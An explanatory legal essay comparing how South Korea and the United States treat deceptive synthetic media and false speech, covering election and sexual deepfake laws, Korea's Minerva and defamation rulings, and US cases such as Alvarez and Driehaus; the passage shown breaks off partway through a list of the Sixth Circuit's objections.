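# Criminalizing deceptive synthetic media in South Korea and the United States

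## Deceptive synthetic media and how each country tests a speech crime

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that software has generated or altered, now mostly with generative AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. South Korea and the United States both punish some deepfakes. South Korea has national criminal bans on sexual deepfakes and on using deepfakes to campaign before elections, as well as older offences of spreading falsehoods. But in the United States, the First Amendment protects much false speech, so legislators have to tie each law to a specific harm.

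Suppose that two weeks before an election, a voter posts a realistic fake video of a candidate admitting to taking bribes. In South Korea, the post can be a crime. Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act (the Election Act) bans making, editing, distributing, screening or posting such material for campaigning in the 90 days before an election, according to an English text from the digital-rights group Open Net Korea (2025). The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 (2025).

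In Sacramento the same post may be protected speech. A federal judge there ruled in August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, that California could not enforce its law on deceptive election media against three makers of political satire. The law allowed civil suits but created no crime, and the order covers only those three, so other Californians cannot simply rely on it. A candidate who could prove defamation could still sue. The difference between Korean and American law causes problems when posts cross borders online. Min (2026), in *Problem of combating fake news in a globalized world*, gives the example of a Korean American in Texas who spreads falsehoods about a Korean election from an American server. Korean prosecutors would struggle to reach that person, and the First Amendment may protect the posts.

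### Three wrongs under one word

Not all statutes use "deepfake" in the sense given above. Article 82-8 of South Korea's Election Act is titled "Election Campaign Using Deep Fake Video" in the English version (National Election Commission, 2024), but it also covers sounds and still images. It applies to material made with AI or similar technology that people would find hard to tell from reality, even if the material depicts no real person and conveys nothing false. California's law instead uses the term "materially deceptive" content. The ruling in *Kohls*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), quotes the definition as media that someone intentionally created or modified digitally and that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. Media made with ordinary editing software can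 meet this definition.

The word also covers wrongs that have little in common. One is sexual violation. A sexual deepfake shows a real, identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without consent. The researcher Baek Mi-yeon and the lawyer Park Bo-ram studied such crimes in Gyeonggi Province in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (2025). They report that victims include entertainers, schoolchildren, university students and soldiers, and that both victims and offenders are concentrated in their teens and twenties. They also find signs in the offenders' motives of a spreading culture of transgression among people who grew up online.

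This wrong can occur without anyone being deceived. Suppose members of a closed chat group order fake nudes of a classmate. They all know the pictures are synthetic because they asked for them. The classmate has still become sexual material against her will, and she still has to sit in a room with people who have looked at the pictures. Labelling them "AI-generated" would change none of this. The pictures harm her because other people have used her face and body for sex without asking her, which is closer to voyeurism than to lying. A fake that everyone recognises makes no claim about her, and that is a fair reason not to call it defamation, which protects reputation, but the harm remains.

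Neither the South Korean offence nor the American one requires proof that a viewer was deceived, although their legal names suggest deception. A judgment of South Korea's Supreme Court, 대법원 (2025), lists the charge as editing and distributing "false images" (허위영상물), next to separate charges under the statute that protects children and adolescents. The offence, in the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes (the Sexual Crimes Act), depends on whether the material sexualises someone's face, body or voice against that person's will. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 uses the term "digital forgery" and requires the forgery to look authentic to a reasonable viewer.

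Deceiving voters differs from the sexual offence because the harm depends on people believing the fake. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, robocalls in what sounded like President Biden's voice urged people not to vote. Those who believed the calls and stayed at home lost their vote, and the public lost some of its reason to trust the result. Biden was harmed too, though perhaps not the most. An honest label would have removed most of the harm, provided people noticed it. Korean officials nonetheless disregard labels during the ban. The Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026) reports that Interior Minister Yoon Ho-jung said, before the June 2026 local elections, that campaigning with AI is illegal with or without a label. Like the sexual offence, the Korean ban therefore covers more than deception, though in a different way.

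The remaining category is false claims about a person or an event, such as a forged confession by a company director or invented footage of a disaster. Synthetic media makes these claims more persuasive, but they can also be made in writing, and older laws on defamation and false information already apply. In practice the wrongs overlap. In February 2026 Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to become mayor of Nam District in Ulsan, posted a fake news report in which an AI-made anchor announced that *TIME* had chosen Park as the person to lead the district. *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), a news report on that year's campaign videos, describes the case. The clip made a false claim about an event to voters, without defaming anyone.

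### The Korean test: proportionality and clarity

The Korean Constitution guarantees freedom of speech in Article 21, and the same article forbids speech that violates the honour or rights of others or undermines public morals. Article 37 allows the legislature to restrict basic rights by statute where national security, public order or public welfare requires it, so long as the essence of the right survives. From this the Constitutional Court has developed a proportionality test of four questions:

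1. Does the law pursue a legitimate purpose?
2. Is the measure suited to that purpose?
3. Would a milder measure have served the purpose equally well?
4. Does the public benefit outweigh the loss to the person whose right the law restricts?

A law that fails on any of them is unconstitutional.

The first two questions are easy to answer for the election ban, because fair elections are a legitimate aim and keeping realistic fakes out of a campaign plainly serves it. The dispute is over whether milder measures would be enough. Critics can argue for compulsory labels, or for a ban limited to clips that are both false and damaging. Defenders can answer that people crop labels off when they repost a clip, and that corrections can't spread fast enough in the last days of a campaign. Either way, the justices would still have to weigh the protection of voters against the loss of harmless uses, such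 as a synthetic video of a candidate who has agreed to it. Open Net Korea filed a constitutional complaint against the ban with the Court on 1 October 2025.

A criminal law must also be clear enough that people can tell from its text what it prohibits, and officials should not be free to decide this afterwards. The Court accepts general terms if judges can give them a settled meaning through ordinary interpretation. It is stricter with laws that restrict speech, because people who are unsure what is prohibited tend to avoid lawful speech as well. In the Minerva decision of 2010, it struck down a ban on false communications because the ban was unclear.

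The phrase "difficult to distinguish from reality" in Article 82-8 sounds like a fairly demanding standard. But in April 2025 the National Election Commission and a self-regulatory body of internet companies told web portal operators that even the slightest possibility of misunderstanding made an election deepfake unlawful, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited* (2025). Almost any clip might mislead somebody, so people who read only the statute would have a different idea of what is safe to post from those who heard only this guidance.

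South Korea's Constitutional Court is separate from its Supreme Court, which heads the ordinary courts and interprets statutes in criminal appeals. The Constitutional Court has nine justices, and six must agree to strike down a statute. It hears cases when an ordinary judge refers a law that a pending trial depends on, or when people complain that a law violates their rights. If the Court strikes down a criminal provision, the ruling generally applies to past cases too, and people convicted under the provision can seek a retrial. The Court can also find a law incompatible with the Constitution but leave it in force until a deadline, to give the National Assembly time to amend it.

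### The American test: sorting speech first

The United States has no separate constitutional court, and any federal trial judge can refuse to enforce a statute, subject to appeal. Judges begin by asking whether a law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on fake videos of candidates is content-based, unlike a limit on the volume of loudspeakers.

Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, and few survive it. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained that a state must prove that the alternatives would fail, not just that its chosen method is easier. Judges are even more suspicious of laws that favour one viewpoint, such as those that punish fakes that hurt candidates but not ones that flatter them.

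Content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. The law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option. Laws that single out particular content sometimes get intermediate scrutiny too. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied it to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, reasoning that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally.

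Some speech falls outside this scheme because it belongs to an unprotected category, such as defamation, fraud, incitement, true threats, obscenity or child sexual abuse material. Deepfake cases often depend on whether the speech fits one of these categories, which are narrow and have their own conditions. The district court noted that fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and suffered actual injury, so intent to deceive is not enough. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that falsity alone does not make speech unprotected.

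David Loy, legal director of the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, says in Fortune's *California's new law against election deepfakes blocked by judge* (2024) that legislators cannot add to the list, and points out that victims of true defamation already have a remedy. The law professor Eugene Volokh is less certain how courts will rule. "Maybe some courts will say it's different when it's a deepfake," he told The Washington Times (2024).

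A law can also fail for overbreadth, meaning it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately forbid. Unusually, even a defendant whose own speech the state could lawfully punish may challenge the law on behalf of everyone else it threatens. Vagueness is a separate ground and works much as it does in South Korea.

Korean and American judges both ask whether milder measures would work, so the two systems look more alike on paper than their results suggest. An American judge first decides which kind of speech or law is at issue, and that choice often settles the case. A Korean justice applies the same four questions to a campaign video as to any other restricted activity, and ends by openly weighing the interests. The Korean constitution also names honour and the rights of others as limits on speech, while the First Amendment names no limits. A Korean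 speech law can still be struck down, as the Minerva provision was, but these differences give its defenders more arguments.

South Korea has one national criminal law, whereas in the United States the states write most criminal law. Congress can create crimes only under the powers the Constitution grants it, usually the power over interstate commerce. The same deepfake may therefore be a crime in one state but not in its neighbour, and it may also break federal law. The First Amendment limits both state and federal laws. Federal statutes also override conflicting state law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from most state-law liability for what their users post, but it does not affect federal criminal law. In August 2025 the Sacramento court relied on Section 230 to block a companion California law on platforms, and the state appealed. Alliance Defending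 Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) sets out the challengers' side of that appeal.

### Who enforces the law in South Korea

Police investigate most Korean deepfake cases. When they believe they have a case against a suspect, they refer it to prosecutors. Korean crime statistics often count these referrals, which are neither charges nor convictions.

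On 2 October 2026, a new Public Prosecution Office replaced South Korea's prosecution service, which had both investigated and indicted for 78 years. Prosecutors now only bring charges and argue them in court, as The Korea Herald's *South Korea launches scaled-down prosecution, new investigation agency in major reform* (2026) reported. They can no longer carry out supplementary investigations, so they have fewer ways to fix a police file with too little evidence, a problem that critics of the reform emphasized.

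A second new body, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, investigates seven classes of major crime, including cybercrime, according to Prokerala's *South Korea's Serious Crimes Investigation Agency to launch in October* (2026). The agency also conducts supplementary investigations into crimes against vulnerable groups, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea abolishes state prosecution service after 78 years, launches new agencies* (2026). These crimes might include some sexual deepfakes of children. The division of jurisdiction between the agency and the police was still unclear a week after the launch, The Korea Times' *New major crimes unit, police likely to face friction over unclear jurisdiction* (2026) reported, and the agency opened with about 1,900 of its planned 2,874 staff.

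The National Election Commission, an independent constitutional body, runs elections and oversees campaigning. Its staff look for unlawful posts, demand their removal and report suspects, but they cannot charge anyone. On 9 February 2026, the commission filed a complaint against Park Seong-jin, its first report to the police since the deepfake provisions entered the Election Act more than two years earlier.

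South Korea also has two media regulators, both under new names since October 2025. The Broadcasting Media Communications Commission (English translations of the name vary) succeeded the Korea Communications Commission and supervises broadcasters and online services. A separate review commission, formerly the Korea Communications Standards Commission, examines individual posts and asks platforms to delete or block them. This can happen long before a court decides whether the person who posted them committed a crime.

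## The Korean case for punishing harmful falsehood

The case for these laws begins with Article 21(4) of the constitution, which makes other people's honour and rights a limit on speech. On this view, speakers already owe a duty to the people they speak about, and a defamation law only enforces it. Article 37(2) lets the legislature restrict speech by statute where necessary. Defenders also argue that some falsehoods injure a person or an election faster than any reply can repair the damage, so leaving the victim to reply is no substitute for a penalty. If these arguments are right, the state may punish such falsehoods, provided the punishment is proportionate to the harm.

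The argument about honour is based on dignity. The Supreme Court of Korea has defined honour as the personal worth that everyone should enjoy on the basis of human dignity and life in society, and as something people need to form relationships. The defendant in that case had talked loudly about someone's real criminal record, so people can lose honour in this sense without anyone telling a lie. The same reasoning applies to sexual deepfakes that deceive nobody, and it can support the 2024 amendments that extended punishment to people who only possess or view them.

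In a 2010 dissent, Constitutional Court justices Lee Dong-heub and Mok Young-joon argued that false information online does severe damage, that users cannot correct it quickly, and that long public arguments over what is true are harmful in themselves. The policy researcher Park Jin-wan (2026), in *[FAKE NEWS] The fine line between policing facts and silencing critics* argues more recently that the Korean platforms Naver and Kakao remove fabricated material fairly quickly, but requests to YouTube or X can take weeks. Victims who sue wait years and rarely recover what they lost, and Park suggests that a heavy penalty might make people think before they post.

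Park Jin-wan also cites a Hyundai Research Institute estimate that fake news costs the Korean economy about 30 trillion won a year, or 1.9 percent of GDP. The figure depends heavily on what counts as fake news, and it doesn't show how much of the cost a law would prevent. Park's article was also defending punitive damages under the revised Network Act, so it supports strong penalties but not necessarily prison. Min calls such laws understandable and in many respects necessary, but points out that they work best as a deterrent to people in South Korea, whom the police can find, and may encourage organised campaigns to move abroad.

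### The Minerva case

The Constitutional Court tested much of this reasoning in the case of a blogger who wrote about the economy in 2008 under the name Minerva on Agora, a forum on the web portal Daum. On 30 July, Minerva posted that currency exchange had stopped because the country's foreign reserves had run out. In another post, Minerva claimed that the government had ordered seven major banks and some big exporters to stop buying dollars. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Criminal Penalty on False Communication* (2010), prosecutors alleged that hundreds of thousands of people had read the first post, and that both had damaged confidence in the government's currency policy and in the country's credit.

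The authorities arrested the blogger Minerva in early 2009. He was Park Dae-sung, a 30-year-old (Park Si-soo, *Constitutional Court Hears Debate on Minerva and Limit of Free Speech*, 2009). Prosecutors relied on Article 47(1) of the Electrical Telecommunication Act, which set a penalty of up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won for publicly making a false communication with intent to harm the public interest. The Seoul Central District Court found no such intent and acquitted him. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, reported that people saw the verdict as a victory for freedom of speech. But prosecutors appealed, and the blogger asked the Constitutional Court to review the provision.

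The Court joined this complaint with one from a defendant named Kim, whose case is closer to synthetic media. Kim had fabricated and posted a photograph, and had also posted a claim that police raped a woman during the protests against American beef imports. A trial judge found Kim guilty in October 2008. None of the constitutional opinions treated the fake photograph differently from the written claims.

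On 28 December 2010 the Court struck down the provision by seven votes to two. The majority objected to the words "public interest" because a criminal law has to be more specific than Articles 21(4) and 37(2), which use similarly broad terms to tell the legislature when it may restrict rights. People disagree about the public interest according to their values, and lawyers disagree too, so judges could not settle the meaning through ordinary interpretation. The same statement can also serve one public interest and harm another. For example, a warning about foreign reserves might protect savers while weakening the currency. The majority concluded that ordinary people could not tell which purposes the law prohibited. Park Si-soo (2010) reports in *Law on Internet to prosecute rumormongers unconstitutional* that opposition legislators said the 49-year-old law had been used to gag anti-government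 bloggers.

Four of the seven justices also found "false communication" unclear. The legislature created the crime in 1961, when people communicated by telephone and telegram, and these justices believed it had meant to punish messages sent under someone else's name. Prosecutors hardly ever charged anyone with the crime for about forty years before they applied it to the content of internet posts.

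Five justices added that the constitution protects false statements. They read Article 21(4) as setting out the responsibilities of speakers and the conditions for restricting speech, without removing any kind of speech from protection. The state may still restrict falsehoods under Article 37(2), as long as the law spells out the danger. They saw little need for this law, reasoning that fact and opinion are hard to separate and that an apparent lie may turn out to be true. Readers can check what they are told, and even a false claim may draw attention to an issue and start a useful debate. The justices also wrote that they knew of no law anywhere that punished spreading false information as such.

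The five justices were a majority of the bench but one vote short of the required six, so the decision rests on the law's vagueness. That left room for the National Assembly to pass a clearer law punishing falsehood.

Lee Dong-heub and Mok Young-joon thought the terms were clear enough. They defined the public interest as the interest of all or most citizens and of the state those citizens make up, and noted that many other statutes used the phrase. They accepted that false information had some constitutional protection, but argued for more lenient review because it contributes little to political debate. They also compared the crime with online defamation, which likewise punishes false statements made with a harmful purpose. They thought the intent requirement kept the crime narrow, citing the acquittal of the blogger Park Dae-sung. The requirement did protect Park from conviction, but only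 after an arrest and a trial, and it did not prevent Kim's conviction.

### False statements in elections

The Court has been more willing to uphold laws that specify what a falsehood endangers. Article 250(2) of the Election Act punishes people who spread false information to stop a candidate from winning. On 27 June 2024 the Court unanimously upheld the part that protects people who intend to stand but are not yet candidates. It held that the provision was necessary for fair elections and did not restrict political speech too much. A losing candidate in the 2018 local elections brought the challenge after being fined for false and defamatory statements about others who planned to run, according to Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court Rules Unconstitutional the 'Person Seeking to Become a Candidate' Clause*.

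In the same case the justices voted six to three to strike down part of Article 251, which punished slander of would-be candidates. It covered false statements, and also true ones unless they concerned the public interest. The Court reasoned that people who want public office can rebut doubts about their fitness, and that the exchange helps voters judge them. It also reasoned that prosecuting accusers would encourage a flood of complaints between rivals. The dissenters replied that the law was aimed only at slander, personal attacks and black propaganda.

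The Court therefore relies on a reply when an accusation may be true, but accepts punishment when it is false. This distinction makes the deepfake ban in Article 82-8 harder to defend, because the ban covers realistic synthetic material even if it conveys nothing false. The ban's defenders can answer that a realistic video may mislead voters about what happened even when no single statement in it is false, but they cannot rely only on the reasoning the Court used to uphold Article 250(2).

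Concern about falsehood has not led the Constitutional Court of Korea to uphold broader restrictions on campaigning either. The Court's *English Summary of Decision* (2015) describes a six-to-two ruling against applying a ban on election materials to internet posts and emails. In January 2021 the Court struck down a rule that made internet news sites verify the real names of people who posted for or against candidates during a campaign. It found the wording clear enough but held that the rule violated the freedom to speak anonymously, according to the Court's *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등* (2021). In March 2023, as Asia Economy reported, it rejected the argument that a wide ban on printed election matter was necessary to prevent black propaganda and false information.

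Even when a law passes these tests, its application can be hard to predict. Article 250(1) of the Election Act punishes false statements that favour a candidate, and judges decide whether a statement is false by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary voter. In July 2020 the Supreme Court overturned a conviction of Lee Jae-myung, then governor of Gyeonggi Province, holding that statements in a candidates' debate are not false merely because they are somewhat inaccurate or exaggerated. In May 2025, when Lee was running for president, the full bench held that other remarks, made on a broadcast and at a parliamentary audit, did break the law, and it sent the case back to the lower court (Supreme Court of Korea, *대법원 2025. 5. 1. 선고 전원합의체 판결 요지*, 2025). Lee won the election and the courts suspended the trial. The dispute that followed extended to whether the crime itself is constitutional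 (임, *대법원 2025. 5. 1. 선고 2025도4697 판결을 통하여 확인된 공직선거법 제250조 제1항의*, 2026).

### Defamation by true statements

South Korea also punishes some true statements, which is hard to defend as a remedy for falsehood. Under Article 307(1) of the Criminal Act, a person who publicly damages someone's reputation by stating facts faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 5 million won. Article 310 exempts true statements made solely for the public interest.

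In 2017 a dog owner wanted to name a veterinarian whose treatment, the owner believed, had led to unnecessary surgery and risked blinding the dog. Fearing prosecution, the owner complained to the Constitutional Court of Korea. By the Court's account, it considered the complaint together with one from a defendant whom a Busan court had fined 500,000 won. The complainants argued that telling the truth should not be a crime in a liberal democracy. They said that a true statement only takes away a "vain reputation" that someone enjoyed because others did not know the facts, and that the law could rely on civil remedies instead.

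The Constitutional Court of Korea upheld the crime of factual defamation by five votes to four on 25 February 2021 (*Case on Crime of Factual Defamation*, 2021). It read Article 21(4) as restating the duties that come with free speech, not as automatic permission to punish, so the law still had to pass the proportionality test. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Criminal defamation by facts law held constitutional*, the majority thought that the internet and social media had increased the need to protect reputations, and that the public interest exemption was broad enough to protect speech.

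The lawyer Lee Sang-hyun, writing in Asia Economy's *[In-Depth Review] Implications of the Constitutional Ruling on 'Defamation by Fact Statement'*, noted that the two sides were closer than the vote suggests. The majority worried about people revealing a hidden illness, someone's sexual orientation or family matters. The four dissenters were also willing to punish such disclosures, but wanted the law to cover nothing else. Privacy therefore explains much of the support for the crime, but it is a weaker reason to allow the prosecution of a dissatisfied customer.

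Lee Sang-hyun expects the Court to strike down the law eventually. In 2016 the Court upheld the equivalent online crime by seven votes to two. By 2021 the number of opposing justices had doubled to four, two short of the number needed to strike down the law. The ban on adultery had a similar history. The Court upheld it by six votes to three in 1990 and struck it down by seven to two in 2015. This pattern is suggestive, but the 2016 and 2021 decisions concerned different statutes, and the justices who voted in 2021 have since left the bench.

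### Why some laws survived

The laws that survived protect something a judge can identify, such as a particular person's reputation or voters' knowledge about a candidate. The law in the Minerva case protected the public interest in general.

Judges' experience with each crime probably mattered as well. In 2013 the justices held that the crime of insult was clear enough (Constitutional Court of Korea, *Punishment of Insult as Criminal Offense Case*, 2017). "Insult" seems hardly more precise than "public interest", but judges had applied it for decades and had almost never applied the telecommunications crime.

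The Court struck down part of the election crime but kept ordinary defamation, even though Article 251 of the Election Act and Article 310 of the Criminal Act both exempted true statements in the public interest. The subject of the speech seems to have made the difference, since people who seek office invite scrutiny, unlike most people with an illness. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Defamation against the President* (2017), a translation of another 2013 decision, also distinguishes speech about public figures and public matters when weighing free expression against reputation.

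Sexual deepfakes of private people are therefore the easiest to punish under this case law, because they injure an identifiable person and banning them restricts little public debate. Fake videos of politicians are harder to punish because voters have an interest in both accurate information and satire.

### The critics at home

Open Net Korea wants the National Assembly to abolish the crime of defamation by true statements. One of its main examples is Bad Fathers, a website that named parents who had not paid child support. A jury of seven unanimously acquitted Koo Bon-chang, who helped run the site. But on 4 January 2024 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, with a suspended fine of 1 million won. The court held that the site used private pressure as a form of punishment, that the parents were not public figures, and that an individual's failure to pay was not in itself a public matter.

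Open Net Korea's *Court Decision on 'Bad Fathers' Case Reveals the Excessiveness and Unconstitutionality* (2024) replies that the site settled nearly 900 cases in three years, and that the government now publishes the names of parents who do not pay, under a law revised in 2021. This doesn't settle the matter, because an official list can have safeguards that a private website lacks. Open Net's point about predictability is stronger. The Constitutional Court relied on the public interest exemption when it upheld the crime in 2021. If a jury and the Supreme Court can disagree completely about what counts as the public interest, speakers cannot count on the exemption. A similar objection brought down the law in the Minerva case.

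Park Kyung-sin, a law professor at Korea University and a co-founder of Open Net, has long made another objection to criminal defamation, that it lets public prosecutors take over private disputes about reputation, which particularly benefits people in power. The Future of Free Speech's *South Korea* (2023) also lists defamation and insult among the laws that raise concern about a chilling effect.

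A scholar can also spend years in court defending a disputed account of history. Park Yu-ha, a professor at Sejong University, published a book in 2013 about the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. An appeal court convicted Park of defaming the women in 2017, and the Supreme Court did not reverse the ruling until October 2023. The Diplomat's *A Turning Point for South Korea's Weaponization of Defamation Laws* (2023) calls the result a victory for academic freedom but warns that other dissenting scholars still face such pressure.

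Defenders reply that the critics underestimate how much publication harms victims. When the Constitutional Court heard the challenge to Article 307(1) in September 2020, the Justice Ministry argued that even true statements can damage honour and privacy, and that later remedies have limited effect, according to the reporter Choi Seok-jin. In April 2021, the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on "Crime of Online Defamation" Prosecutable without Criminal Complaint by Victim* (2021) upheld a rule that lets prosecutors pursue online defamation by false statements without a complaint from the victim. Asia Economy reported that victims might otherwise stay silent for fear of retaliation or further harm to their reputation. Women's groups made a related argument when they demanded tougher action against sexual deepfakes in 2024, and legislators responded with heavier penalties.

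The same laws also harm other victims. *A Reconsideration of Defamation by Stating True Facts*, a Korean paper on the abolition debate, describes counter-suits against victims of sexual violence and a petition for repeal that tens of thousands of people endorsed. Lee Sang-hyun cites the case of someone punished for going to a perpetrator's workplace and telling people there about a sexual assault. Most of these disputes are over true statements. A law limited to falsehoods and intimate private facts, which is roughly what the four dissenters of 2021 wanted, would still let the victim of a deepfake go to the police.

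Senior judges have also become wary of broad liability. The Supreme Court (대법원) wrote in March 2021 that speech on public matters deserves the greatest possible protection, but that private interests need protection too. In a civil case about political speech, the court warned that freedom of expression would become hollow and insecure if judges defined defamation too broadly or left its limits unclear.

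Since March 2026, people have been able to ask the Constitutional Court to overturn judgments of the ordinary courts. By late June they had filed 1,075 petitions, nine of which had reached the full bench. The ninth came from two reporters at the public broadcaster KBS, whom a court had held liable for defamation for reporting facts, including an entrepreneur's criminal convictions, according to Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court to Hear Journalists' Petition Over Defamation Liability for Reporting Facts*.

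## The American case for protecting false speech

In the Minerva case, five Korean justices argued that the constitution protects false statements. Eighteen months later, six American justices took a similar view in the case of a man who had lied about a medal. They saw little value in the lie itself, but they worried about how officials might use a general power to punish falsehood.

In 2007, at his first public meeting as a board member of a California water district, Xavier Alvarez introduced himself as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had not received the medal. At other times, he falsely claimed to have played hockey for the Detroit Red Wings and to have married a starlet from Mexico. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, with up to a year in prison if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded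 guilty but reserved the right to challenge the law. He seems to have wanted only respect, since nothing suggested that he had lied to get money or a job. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine Supreme Court justices found the Act unconstitutional, but they disagreed about why.

### Three opinions about a medal

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four justices. The government had quoted earlier judgments in which the Supreme Court called false statements valueless. Kennedy answered that those cases all involved defamation, fraud or another legally recognised harm, and that none concerned a law that punished falsity alone. Public officials who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Judges created that requirement to protect speakers, and the government was now trying to use it to justify punishing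 them.

Kennedy also objected to the Act's reach. It applied to a lie told to anyone at any time, even in a whisper at home. If Congress could make this lie a crime, it could also criminalize lies about other subjects, and Kennedy saw no clear limit to that power.

The plurality then applied strict scrutiny. Kennedy accepted that the government had good reason to protect the medal, but wanted proof that lies like Alvarez's directly damaged its standing. The government offered only common sense, and it did not show that true speech would fail to repair the damage. People had thought Alvarez a phony even before the FBI investigated him, and once the lie came out, newspapers reported it, strangers mocked him online and a fellow board member called for his resignation. Kennedy wrote, "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." A public database of medal winners would make later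 impostors easier to catch.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result by a milder test. Breyer called it intermediate scrutiny but noted that the Court had sometimes used the term "proportionality" review, and it resembles the Korean test. A court weighs the harm to speech against the importance of the law's aim, and considers how far the law achieves that aim and whether a less restrictive law could do so. Breyer thought this test was enough for lies about easily checked facts, which rarely add much to public debate. He considered laws about false statements on history, religion or social science more dangerous, and said they had often called for strict scrutiny.

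The Stolen Valor Act failed even the milder test. Breyer pointed out that falsehoods can spare someone embarrassment or stop a panic, and that a broad ban invites selective prosecution. Officials might charge a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero but ignore other people's false claims. A narrower law might survive, such as one requiring proof that the lie caused specific harm or was at least material, meaning that it mattered to the people who heard it. Congress followed this advice in part. A new Stolen Valor Act, which President Obama signed in 2013, punishes people who lie about military service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*.

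Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought the old Act narrow enough. He argued that false statements of fact have no value in themselves and deserve protection only where punishing them would deter true speech, which Alvarez's lawyer conceded the Act would not do. He also thought the lies did considerable harm. In one year more than 600 Virginia residents falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which the country had awarded only 3,476 times since 1861. The database would not solve the problem, because the Defense Department said it could cover only certain top honours awarded since 2001. Alito doubted that financial motive should decide which lies can be punished, because a dollar given to a man posing as a veteran would then count for more than damage to the whole system of honours.

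The dissent gives deepfake laws only limited support. Alito agreed that laws against false statements about history, science and other matters of public concern would also threaten true speech, and wrote that "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth". None of the nine justices would have let the government punish falsehood in public debate generally.

### Which opinion counts

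Because no opinion won five votes, lawyers still argue about which test applies. Under a rule from *Marks v. United States* (1977), lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning on the winning side, which in this case would be Breyer's.

The choice between Breyer's test and Kennedy's matters for synthetic media. Suppose a state makes it a crime to post a realistic fake video of a bank's chief executive announcing that the bank is insolvent, if the person knows that the video is fake and likely to cause a run. Under Breyer's test, the state could argue that its law requires knowledge and a specific harm, as he recommended. Under Kennedy's, the state would also have to prove that a prompt denial from the bank would not be enough to prevent a run, which is difficult before anyone has broken the law. Kennedy and Breyer have both left the Court, so predicting which test the current justices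 would choose is partly guesswork.

For political falsehoods, two federal appeals courts have chosen strict scrutiny, though neither relied on *Alvarez* alone.

### From medals to elections

Minnesota had made it a crime to spread false paid campaign material about a ballot question, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Two groups that campaigned against school-funding measures challenged the law, and the county attorneys defending it argued that Breyer's test from *Alvarez* should apply. The Eighth Circuit refused to apply it in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a ruling that binds federal trial courts in Minnesota and six other states. The court reasoned that Alvarez's lie was not political speech, and that laws restricting political speech face strict scrutiny whatever the rule for other lies. It cited Breyer's own warning that although political lies are more likely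 to change what people do, prosecuting them is especially dangerous because it can change the result of an election.

Minnesota let anyone file a complaint, and the Eighth Circuit thought the filing itself did the damage. A campaign accused of lying had to respond in the busiest weeks before the vote, usually with a lawyer, and the accusation would reach the news whether or not it was justified. One complaint in a school bond dispute challenged 17 statements. A judge dismissed the claims about 14 of them at the outset, and after a month a panel dismissed the other three. The law covered only knowing or reckless falsehoods, but this did not prevent the harm because nobody had to prove knowledge or recklessness before filing.

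The best evidence on this point came from Ohio, which had a similar law. Its attorney general, Michael DeWine, represented the state's election commission before the Supreme Court but also filed a separate brief describing how complainants abused the system. Between 2001 and 2010, the commission found violations in 90 cases and dismissed 48 after a hearing. It dismissed another 112 because the complainant had withdrawn or stopped pursuing the complaint, typically after the election, and 260 because it found no probable cause. Fewer than one in five of these complaints ended in a finding against the speaker. The figures also offer some support for the law, since the commission found against the speaker in about two-thirds of the cases it decided after a hearing, and some campaigns were evidently lying.

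One of those complaints led to the ruling on Ohio's own law. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Driehaus complained to the commission, and a panel found probable cause to believe that the group had broken the law. He then lost the election and withdrew the complaint. The group had already sued to challenge the law, and in June 2014 the Supreme Court held unanimously that it could do so without waiting to be prosecuted, according to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*.

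The case shows why judges are reluctant to let officials rule on political truth. Whether the Affordable Care Act pays for abortions depends on what counts as paying for them, and Ohio voters were entitled to argue about that. When the case returned to the trial court, Judge Timothy Black began the ruling, *SBA List v Ohio Election* (2014), with the plaintiffs' summary of their position. They claimed a right not to have the government judge the truth of their political statements, not a right to lie. Black agreed, though he also wrote that lies have no place in politics.

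The appeals judges upheld the decision in the Sixth Circuit's *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al* (2016). In 1991 the same court had allowed Ohio to punish knowing falsehoods about candidates, but it held that *Alvarez* had undermined the earlier decision. It accepted that fair elections were a compelling interest and found five faults in the way Ohio pursued it:

- **Timing.** A final ruling might come only after the election, when it protected nobody. An early finding of probable cause could damage a candidate who had done nothing wrong.
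- **Screening.** Nobody filtered out frivolous complaints before the first hearing.
- **Materiality.** The law covered trivial lies, such as one about a candidate's shoe size.
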